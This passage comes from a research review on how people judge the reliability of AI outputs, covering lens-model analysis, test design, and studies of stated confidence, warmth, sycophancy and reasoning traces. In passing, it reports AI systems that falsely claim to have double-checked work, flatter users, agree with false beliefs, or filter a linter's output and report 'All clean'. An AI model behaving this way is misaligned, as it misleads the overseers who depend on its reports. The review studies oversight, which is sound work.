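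r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

| Symbol | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between judgements and the truth, called achievement | How well her ratings follow the actual quality |
| Re | Correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues | How much the reports give away about the work |
| Rs | Correlation between her judgements and the weighted sum that best predicts them | How consistently she uses the cues |
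| G | Correlation between the predictions of the two formulas | Whether she gives the cues the weights they deserve |
| C | Correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained | Whether she picks up something true that the listed cues miss |

Suppose the reports are weak evidence, with an Re of 0.3. The developer is very consistent, with an Rs of 0.9, and weighs the cues sensibly, with a G of 0.8. She has no other source of insight, so C is 0. Her achievement is then

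r = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.22.

If training raised her G and Rs to 1, the maximum, she would reach only 0.30. If the reports became twice as informative and her G and Rs stayed the same, she would reach 0.43. When cues are weak, a company gains more by improving what the agent shows than by teaching people to interpret it.

The developer can exceed the ceiling only through C. If she opens the action log and notices something that no cue on the researchers' list captures, the second term also affects her accuracy. A C of 0.2 would raise her accuracy from 0.22 to 0.30.

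These values for the reader are realistic. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens studies covering 259 judgement tasks, on subjects from weather to job candidates. On average, G was 0.81 and Rs was 0.80, both close to the developer's, but Re was 0.79 and achievement was 0.55. People were about as consistent, and weighed the cues about as well, in unpredictable tasks as in predictable ones. Their judgements were less accurate in unpredictable tasks because the cues were worse. G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more, which is a reason to doubt that a longer trace leads to better judgement.

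Achievement alone can be misleading. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides. Their ratings had almost exactly zero correlation with how long the patients lived. The slides may have held no information about survival, or the pathologists may have looked at the wrong features, and each problem calls for a different remedy.

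*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* applied the equation to lie detection and found that people rarely rely on the wrong cues. Their judgements closely matched the available behaviour, but liars and truth-tellers behave too much alike. On this evidence, making them behave more differently, for instance through the questions they have to answer, would catch more lies than teaching people what to look for. If reports from trustworthy and untrustworthy agents are also too alike, training overseers to tell them apart would be mostly wasted.

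The equation is based on correlations, so it does not account for the overall level of trust. A developer who rates everything 30 points too high can still score perfectly. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* objects that the equation captures how well people judge but not how they reach their judgements. A good fit does not mean that the developer adds up weighted cues in her head.

### Ways to set up a test

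Most of a good agent's work is right, so researchers who only observe ordinary use will see few failures. If 95% of outputs are right, a person who judges 20 will see one wrong output on average, and every interface will look fine. The usual remedy is to show people equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, as in the false-trust study, where each person judged four of each. A balanced set is good for measuring how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones, but bad for predicting how often they will be misled in practice. False trust depends on the share of outputs that are wrong, and people who notice that half the answers are wrong may become more careful than they would be at work.

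To find out whether a particular cue affects people, researchers can keep the output the same and change only the cue. Chen and colleagues kept each recommendation and its supporting reviews fixed, and presented them with no account of the AI's reasoning, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough, or an account that claimed to have double-checked the requirement it had got wrong. Any change in people's verdicts must come from the account. Such an experiment cannot show that people are foolish to respond to the cue, because the researchers attached it equally to good and bad work, which made it uninformative within the experiment. If detailed accounts do go with better work in real life, people who favour them are applying a sensible rule that the experiment's design has made useless.

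The opposite experiment keeps the presentation the same, varies the reliability it is supposed to reflect, and checks whether people's judgements follow. Liao and Sundar recommend this as the formal test of whether a cue leads to well-calibrated trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did something close to it in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* People answered questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed some of them with an AI assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

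When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. So people did not pick up on whatever distinguished the two in conversation. But the experiment alone can't show whether there were any cues to pick up on. The conversations were free-form, and the assistants struggled to defend some wrong answers coherently, so people may have missed cues that were there. To find out whether the cues were weak or people read them poorly, researchers would need to score the transcripts for cues, as in a lens study.

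Researchers can also plant known faults in otherwise good work and count how many of them people find. They then know exactly what is wrong, which they seldom do with natural errors. They also need harmless versions of the same work as controls, because an overseer who rejects everything will catch every fault. A test with planted errors alone would have ranked Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B among the best of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, because it caught nearly all the errors. But in the condition with the false claim of double-checking, it also rejected 96% of the correct recommendations.

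Researchers choose which faults to plant, which limits what these tests can show. In the restaurant study, each bad recommendation broke one requirement, and a review that exposed the problem was always on screen. Chen and colleagues say that their result does not cover hidden errors. Experiments with agents that mislead their overseers come closer to testing hidden errors, as do blind audits, in which investigators look for a flaw without knowing what it is.

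All of these experiments test a cue as it is today. By the argument about mimicry, a cue may stop working once developers train agents to display it, so it needs to be tested again after that training. Suppose agents write "I'm not sure this is complete" after 40% of bad jobs and 10% of good ones. An overseer who rejects work with that phrase and accepts the rest has a respectable d′ of 1.03. The developer then trains the agents on ratings from people who dislike hesitation, and the phrase now follows 5% of bad jobs and 4% of good ones. The same rule now gives a d′ of 0.11.

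A retest of this kind should use the same tasks before and after training, and it should record which failures remain. If training has also made the agents better, the remaining errors may be harder to notice for reasons unrelated to the cue. A cue that passes the retest can still fail after longer training or against an attacker who deliberately copies it. Still, a large drop in the cue's accuracy is about the clearest evidence available that it was easy to fake.

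### What can distort the results

Participants who can work out the answer themselves may ignore the agent's explanation, and then the experiment measures their expertise. Palod and colleagues dealt with this by giving very hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry to high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. This isolates the effect of the explanation but is less realistic, because a developer who doubts a coding agent can run the tests again. Often the most useful thing a cue can do is prompt her to run them, and an experiment that forbids checking cannot detect this benefit. A more realistic experiment would let participants check, make checking take time, and record who does it.

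Small samples are another problem. With 25 people per group and eight judgements each, as in the false-trust study, chance can easily produce a gap of nearly ten percentage points in accuracy between two groups, and more if each person's judgements are similar to one another. Jones and colleagues had 123 students in their first experiment, but only 80 were in the comparison between the half-right and the always-wrong assistant, which was inconclusive. The number of tasks matters as much as the number of people. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgements, but on only 19 restaurant tasks, and they rightly treated the task as the unit when calculating their margins of error.

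Small studies are especially misleading when journals prefer striking results. *Lessons From Pinocchio* used simulations to show that publication bias, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates may have greatly inflated the reported strength of many cues to lying. Likewise, a reported link between a certain phrase and an AI agent's failure will probably be weaker when someone repeats the study.

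Most experiments use mock-ups, in which participants have little at stake and the cues are laid out neatly. *The effect of improving task representativeness* compared nurses' assessments of patients' risk from written cases and from realistic physical simulations. The nurses were less accurate with the simulations. They were just as consistent, but their G was lower, meaning that they weighted the vital signs less well in the more realistic setting. People who read an agent's report well in a tidy experiment might likewise do worse with several windows open.

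Feedback can make an experiment unrealistic in the opposite direction. Kaufmann and colleagues excluded studies that gave judges feedback because managers and doctors often never learn whether they were right. People who oversee agents often don't find out either, so the 48% that Jones and colleagues found without feedback is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the 21% they found with it.

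Finally, participants may be on their guard because they have been warned. The consent form in the experiments by Jones and colleagues mentioned some deception, and Chen and colleagues told their model overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong. Ethics boards often require such warnings. Researchers can still compare groups that all received the same warning, but the absolute figures are hard to apply to settings without one. A warning may only make people stricter, which would change the criterion, or it may also make them read more closely, which would raise d′. Where the rules allow it, researchers could find out by warning only half the participants and comparing both measures.

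## Experiments on stated confidence, warmth and human-like manner

A coding agent can write "I'm confident this fixes the bug" in a friendly tone whether or not the fix works. Whether this manner helps the developer depends on whether it changes how much she trusts the agent and whether it correlates with reliable work. Most experiments on confidence, warmth and human-likeness have used chatbots that answer questions or give advice. These tasks are simpler than an agent's, but researchers often know which answers are right.

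### Stated confidence

A language model writes an answer by computing how probable each possible next word is. Researchers can use these probabilities to work out how probable the model's chosen answer was compared with the alternatives. This measure, the model's internal confidence, tends to be higher when the answer is right, but users normally see only the text.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches users. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Few participants could check the exam answers. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

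The researchers compared people with models by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and a little over 0.3 for the people. People also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions.

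The ordinary explanations may have lacked the useful cue. The example that Steyvers and colleagues print gives the answer, a reason and then the answer again, with no indication of the model's confidence. In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, this would be a failure of cue availability.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their internal confidence. Ratings tracked the stated confidence for all three models. A model can easily express doubt when told to. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it added that they might not be moving in the same direction.

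Small differences in phrasing can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer that opened with a given phrase:

| Opening phrase | Reliance |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |

The percentages in the full list all come in steps of four points, so each is probably based on only about 25 judgements. The exact order of neighbouring phrases therefore means little, but the range across the list is still very wide.

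Whether a hedge is in the first person may matter too. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment with 404 people, publishing their plan before they collected the data. People who read answers with first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that may have been due to chance.

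People respond to hedges, so a hedge would help them if it appeared mainly on doubtful answers. Steyvers and colleagues estimated how much by reanalyzing only the ratings from their second set of experiments where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, presumably because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs to find a better one. A developer is in a stronger position because she can respond to a doubtful report by running more tests.

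In this simulation, nobody used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its internal confidence. Such a chatbot might do better than the simulation suggests, because people would learn that its hedges reflected its confidence. The idea is also harder to apply to agents, because a program can compare the probabilities of four multiple-choice answers, but a change to four files has no such list of alternatives. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". A developer of agents could try the same with "Is this fix complete?", but success on trivia doesn't guarantee that the probability would be informative about a fix.

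To keep such a hedge accurate, software needs to choose the wording from the measured probability. If the model chooses the words itself, training for approval can teach it to sound sure. The models in these experiments are also old. People will probably continue to respond to words like "certain" in the same way, but the gap between what newer models compute and what their text conveys could be larger or smaller.

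### Longer answers

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People rated answers with long explanations as most likely to be right and answers with no explanation as least likely. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations, where they scored 54%, than with no explanation, where they scored 57%.

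Since the researchers set the length themselves, their experiment cannot show whether long answers are usually better. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides some evidence on this, from an experiment that recorded the length and correctness of each answer from five models. Every extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate about 0.3 percentage points lower. GPT-3.5's long explanations were 81 words, or roughly 500 characters, longer than its short ones, which at that rate would correspond to an error rate about 1.6 points lower. Trusting a longer answer slightly more therefore has some basis, but length is a very weak sign of accuracy.

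### Confident accusations

People are not always persuaded by a confident AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether short personal stories, such as accounts of a car accident, were true. Next to each story, they saw an AI lie detector's verdict on a scale from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "true"), then gave their own verdict on the same scale. The researchers had made up the detector. Its verdicts were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time, about as often as an unaided person's, for the other.

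People moved their ratings an average of 19 points towards "true" when the detector called a story a lie, but only 5 points the other way when it called a story true. They also moved further away from confident verdicts than from hesitant ones, so the researchers concluded that people tend to reject an overconfident AI.

That conclusion is weakened because the scale itself could produce much of the pattern. A participant who ignored the detector and left her slider in the middle would differ by 5 points from a hesitant verdict of −5 and by 45 points from a confident verdict of −45. Her distance from the verdict would grow with the detector's confidence even though that confidence had no effect on her.

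The difference between responses to "lie" and "true" verdicts is more convincing, because the scale is symmetrical. Regardless of direction, people's judgments stayed about equally close to the detector's "true" verdicts at every level of confidence, but moved further from its "lie" verdicts as confidence rose. People are reluctant to call someone a liar, and the detector's stated confidence apparently doesn't overcome this. Bond and DePaulo's judges also leaned towards belief. Participants who thought they were better than the detector also tended to differ more from its verdicts.

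Their reluctance led them to overrule a good detector, which made them less accurate. People with the good detector scored 76% on the measure Steyvers and colleagues used, while the detector alone scored 90%. People with the poor detector scored 57%, not clearly better than the 54% it scored alone. Paying more attention to how confident the detector seemed would not have helped, because the researchers had assigned confidence levels at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one.

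An AI reviewer makes a similar accusation when it reports a false claim in another agent's work. Developers may find it easier to accuse a program than a person, so the reluctance may not carry over. But if it does, a confident warning could have less effect than an equally confident "All clean".

### Warmth

Several companies now train their models to sound friendly and caring. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether this affects the accuracy of the models' answers. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, while trying to keep the content the same. Then they trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

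The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the chance of an error by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on the medical questions. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but that range is well above the average and can't describe the typical question.

The gap widened when the user seemed vulnerable or mistaken. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the question came with an expression of sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief. In the researchers' illustration, a user who is feeling low says she thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one expresses sympathy and tells her she is right. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives a more worrying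 example on its page about the study. Most models will confirm that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm model called it "an interesting response".

Training a model on almost anything can damage it, so the researchers checked whether something other than warmth explained the extra errors. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, four of the five warm models did about as well as their originals, and the smallest scored lower on one test. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. In the most telling check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points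 below.

A company can also make a model warmer just by adding an instruction. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested this on two models. The instruction generally added fewer errors than training did, and less consistently, but when the user stated a wrong belief, the error rate rose by up to 12 percentage points in one model and 14 in the other.

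Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn to combine warmth with inaccuracy from human writing. Someone who wants to comfort a friend often avoids contradicting her, and a model that learns comforting phrases from human text may also learn this avoidance. If so, warmth is an informative cue, but it indicates lower accuracy where a trusting user would assume higher, since the warmer version of each model was the less accurate one.

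This result applies to two versions of one model, such as a familiar assistant before and after an update makes it friendlier. It doesn't mean that the friendliest product on the market is the worst. A company could train for warmth and accuracy together, and one with a large budget may achieve both better than a small competitor with a curt chatbot.

The experiment did not measure whether people trust the warm models more. Evidence on that comes from research on flattery.

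### Agreement and flattery

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common this is in advice about personal life. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writers of all these posts to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

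They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community that they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel of their own in a live chat with a model that either endorsed or challenged their behaviour.

People trusted the flattering AI more. The trust questionnaire had separate scales for performance and morality, which are close to what Mayer called ability and integrity. In the first experiment and the live chat, people rated the flattering AI 6% to 8% higher on performance and 6% to 9% higher on morality. They were also 13% more inclined to ask it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

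The advice also changed what people intended to do. After flattering replies, participants were more convinced that they had been right (by 25% in the live chat and 62% in the first experiment) and less willing to make amends. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

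An AI's agreement is a poor guide to the quality of its advice when it also agrees with many people who are in the wrong. Suppose half of the people who ask about a quarrel are in the wrong, and an AI sides with 51% of those people and 90% of the others. Its support raises the chance that a user is in the right from 50% to only 64%. Support from a friend who sided with 10% of the people in the wrong and 90% of the others would raise it to 90%.

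Every reply either endorsed the user or disapproved, because in trials people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The gap in trust may therefore come partly from irritation at criticism, not only from pleasure at praise. This makes little difference to a developer choosing between an agent that objects to her plan and one that goes along with it, because either reaction would lead her to trust the agreeable agent more. On this evidence, users might well put more trust in the coding agents in *Low-Cost Assays* that went along with users' mistakes.

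Style mattered much less than agreement. In the first experiment, half of the replies had a warm, human-like style and half had a neutral, machine-like one. Style alone had no clear effect on trust, the perceived quality of the replies or people's wish to return. It seemed to weaken the link between flattery and moral trust, but the margin of error for that result only just excluded zero.

Telling people they are dealing with an AI may not protect them from its flattery either. In the second experiment, participants read the same AI-written replies, labelled as written by either a person or an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but its flattery changed their view of the quarrel about as much as the supposed person's did. Everett and colleagues described the same combination of lower trust and similar influence for AI moral advisers.

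Even if a friendly tone alone does little for trust, training a model to be warm may still lead users to trust it more, because the training also makes the model agree with users' mistakes, and this agreement may increase trust. Experiments support each of these two steps separately, but none so far has tested both on the same model.

### Human-like manner

Researchers knew long before today's chatbots that people apply social cues to machines. In *Detecting the Trustworthiness of Novel Partners in Economic Exchange* (2012), David DeSteno and colleagues had pairs of strangers talk, either in person or online, and then play a game in which each could share tokens or keep them. People predicted their partner's behaviour more accurately after talking in person. Leaning away, crossing the arms, touching the face and touching the hands were, in combination, associated with selfish play.

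The team then had people talk with a robot that made either these four gestures or neutral ones. Those who saw the four gestures trusted the robot less and shared less with it. The gestures had been a clue to what would happen in the game when a person made them, but the researchers chose the robot's gestures, which had no connection with what it would do. People judged the robot by a rule that had worked for human partners.

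A text chatbot can have a name, a face and a chatty style, even though it can't use body language. In *Tricking into Trusting*, Krämer, Lamia and colleagues (2025) describe the worry that such social cues might create more trust than a system deserves. But the title of another paper, Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann's *My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend* (2025), refers to human-like chatbot design that does not foster trust.

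*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. The researchers first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterward, 75% rated the chatbot at least somewhat conscious, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when they described in their own words what had made it seem human or not. More mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

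The researchers used these answers to build four versions of the chatbot, which they tested on 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. One change, to its design, gave it a human name and icon, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The other made it more sociable by adding warmth, empathy and questions about the user. Each person used a version with one of these changes, both or neither.

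With both changes, ratings of how human the chatbot seemed rose by about 0.4 on a five-point scale, and people wrote more to it, but they did not trust it more. In a game with real payoffs, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and on average they gave the most and least human-like versions almost exactly the same amount. Using an equivalence test, the researchers could rule out any difference larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a small effect.

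They suggest that trust held steady because the changes barely affected people's ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence. This fits the idea that trust depends on perceived ability, but the experiment did not test that idea directly.

The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, people reported more trust in the more human-like chatbot, while in Japan they reported less trust in the version with a human name and style but no extra warmth. The researchers rightly call these results exploratory. Each version had only about 100 people per country, and the researchers compared many outcomes, so some differences like these would turn up by chance.

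Trust may also have stayed the same because the conversations were about food and the chatbot had no task at which it could fail. Sharing points with a chatbot is quite different from letting it change a payment system. All four researchers did this work at Google, which sells chatbots. The data are public, so that is no reason to dismiss the result, but a replication by researchers elsewhere, in a setting with real risks, would be more persuasive.

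The experiment did not measure whether the human-like versions were more or less accurate. All the versions ran on the same model, so human-likeness could not have helped anyone pick the more capable one. But the sociable versions got their warmth from instructions, much like the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint. A company that used this design might therefore make its chatbot less accurate while people kept trusting it as much as before.

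| Cue | Does it move trust? | Does it go with reliability? |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | Yes for ordinary answers, but people resisted confident accusations of lying | Not by default, as far as the evidence goes. It can if software ties the wording to internal confidence |
| Longer explanation | Yes, upwards | Barely |
| Warm tone | Little or not at all by itself | Inversely, between two versions of the same model |
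| Agreement with the user | Yes, upwards | No, when the AI also agrees with people who are wrong |
| Human-like chatbot design | Not on average, perhaps in some countries | Untested, though added warmth may increase errors |
| A robot's gestures | Yes, downwards | No |

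## Experiments on explanations and visible reasoning

An explanation gives the reader something specific to check, unlike a confident tone. If a coding agent explains that a bug came from a missing time-zone conversion, the developer can look for the conversion. An explanation could therefore help people spot bad work, but it could also make bad work look sound.

Many current models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies often show users only a summary of this trace. A model can also write an explanation after it has answered, called a post-hoc explanation. This explanation may be unrelated to how the model reached its answer, and a different model can write it.

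### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The false-trust study by Palod and colleagues compared all of these kinds of text. The high-school graduates in it judged eight answers to hard exam problems, four right and four wrong, all from DeepSeek's R1 model. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct verdict on top of a $3 fee. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five versions:

- the answer alone
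- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o mini
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, for which the researchers told another model, DeepSeek V3, to explain why the answer was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which listed reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

V3 got the same instruction whether the answer was right or wrong, so its one-sided explanations argue for the answer in both cases. The two-sided explanations are less like a review than they sound. For one calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, the case against the answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong, but did not identify any that R1 had made.

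The paper reports how often people accepted right and wrong answers, and d′ follows from those two rates.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
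| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. An explanation that only persuaded people would make them accept more answers of both kinds without changing d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart. With a trace, people accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, and their d′ was slightly higher than with the two-sided explanation. The one-sided explanation comes closest to the description, but it also raised acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones, by 14 points compared with 4.

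Another table in the paper gives slightly different numbers but supports the same conclusion. Its figures for accuracy and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted) imply that traces raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76% and of wrong answers from about 53% to 55%, which corresponds to a rise in d′ from 0.19 to 0.58.

All four kinds of explanation lowered false trust compared with the answer alone, though the paper also claims that traces and post-hoc explanations increased it. In a footnote, the paper acknowledges the high figure for the answer alone and suggests that people with limited knowledge could not judge a bare answer. That is probably right, but it is also a reason to think that the explanations gave them useful information.

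None of this proves that traces help, because with groups this small, chance alone could produce the 7-point gap in accuracy between the trace and the answer alone. The gap of 0.42 in d′ has a margin of error of about 0.5. The paper contains no test of this comparison, because its statistical models compare every other version with the two-sided explanation. Those tests show the following:

- People who saw the answer alone were less accurate than people with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032, meaning that a gap this large would arise about 3% of the time if there were no real difference).
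- People with the one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017).
- People with the trace were as accurate as people with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.93). They accepted more wrong answers, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.14).

Even the first of these results is uncertain. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, the two-sided explanation had a 7.3-point advantage over the answer alone, but the range, from −2.6 to 17.0, includes zero.

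The evidence that traces persuade people is no stronger than the evidence that they inform them. Traces raised the share of all answers that people accepted from 57.3% to 64.5%, an increase about as large and as uncertain as the rise in accuracy. The study supports more modest conclusions. Some explanation is probably better than none for people who cannot solve the problem themselves, and people are more likely to accept a wrong answer when the explanation is one-sided than when it is two-sided. The study does not show whether the trace or the two-sided explanation is better. No version made people good at the task, since the best groups were right about 60% of the time and guessing would give 50%.

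### What readers already know

Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem. The next table shows their accuracy, with false trust in brackets.

| What participants saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
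| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who thought they knew the solution did best with no explanation. These groups may be too small to show that explanations distract experts. Eight correct verdicts out of 13 would give 61.5%, and ten would give 76.9%.

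The other two columns matter more because those people had to depend on the explanation, and there the trace beat the bare answer by 12 to 14 points. For people entirely reliant on the AI, the trace had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust, although Palod and colleagues recommend the two-sided explanation for them.

People were poor judges of which explanations had helped them. After each verdict, they reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the traces, even though V3 had written the one-sided explanations from the question and answer alone, without access to R1's reasoning.

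The paper's percentages imply that when people found a trace helpful, they accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.2. When they did not, they accepted 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.8. Perhaps a trace that reads smoothly makes people less careful. But they rated its helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

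Other evidence also suggests that visible flaws are useful. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and inconsistencies in the text made them rely less on wrong ones. A company that polishes its explanations may therefore be removing a cue that readers need to spot wrong answers.

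### When the person knows something the AI does not

The exam problems put the human at a disadvantage, but a developer often knows things that the agent has no access to. For example, she may know that an important customer still uses a function that looks unused. She should then overrule the agent even if it gives good reasons for deleting the function.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment that created this situation for 752 people playing hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others in determining who was a good hire. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had the personality rating, and the researchers told participants so. Each participant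 made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again, and was paid for every correct decision.

One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. The others watched the reasoning appear word by word, with either one line of argument or three, all leading to the same recommendation.

When participants had the extra rating, their final decisions matched the AI's 77.3% of the time without any reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The reasoning could not take personality fit into account, but it still made people agree with the AI more often. The increase of about four points is small but, with this many participants, very unlikely to be due to chance. Tripling the length of the reasoning made no clear difference. Participants had to commit to a decision before seeing the recommendation, so the effect cannot come from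 their never having thought about the candidate.

It is harder to establish whether this made their decisions worse. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points in the group without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. But they report that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when agreeing with the AI was usually wise. The groups that saw reasoning therefore started with higher accuracy, which explains part of why they improved less. Comparing the groups' accuracy in the last 20 rounds would be better evidence than comparing their gains.

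The result also covers only overall agreement, so it doesn't show whether reasoning affected discrimination. The reasoning looked much the same in both halves of the experiment, and nothing in the text could have warned participants that it had become less valuable. They had to infer this from what the researchers had told them about the missing rating, and they did so only partly.

### Which flaws people notice

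An explanation can expose bad work only if the reader notices what is wrong with it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in AI reasoning and counted how many readers found them. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short description of a moral situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants said whether they thought the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

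| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

If the 15.5% counts as the rate of false alarms, d′ is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for missing steps. People are thus reasonably able to spot a flawed explanation, but they find a missing step much harder to notice than a false statement. AI models that did the same task had the same weakness. Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in unaltered reasoning from six models.

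This is a problem for anyone who oversees a coding agent. When the agent filtered a linter's output and reported "All clean", every statement in its account could have been accurate, but the account was flawed because of what it left out.

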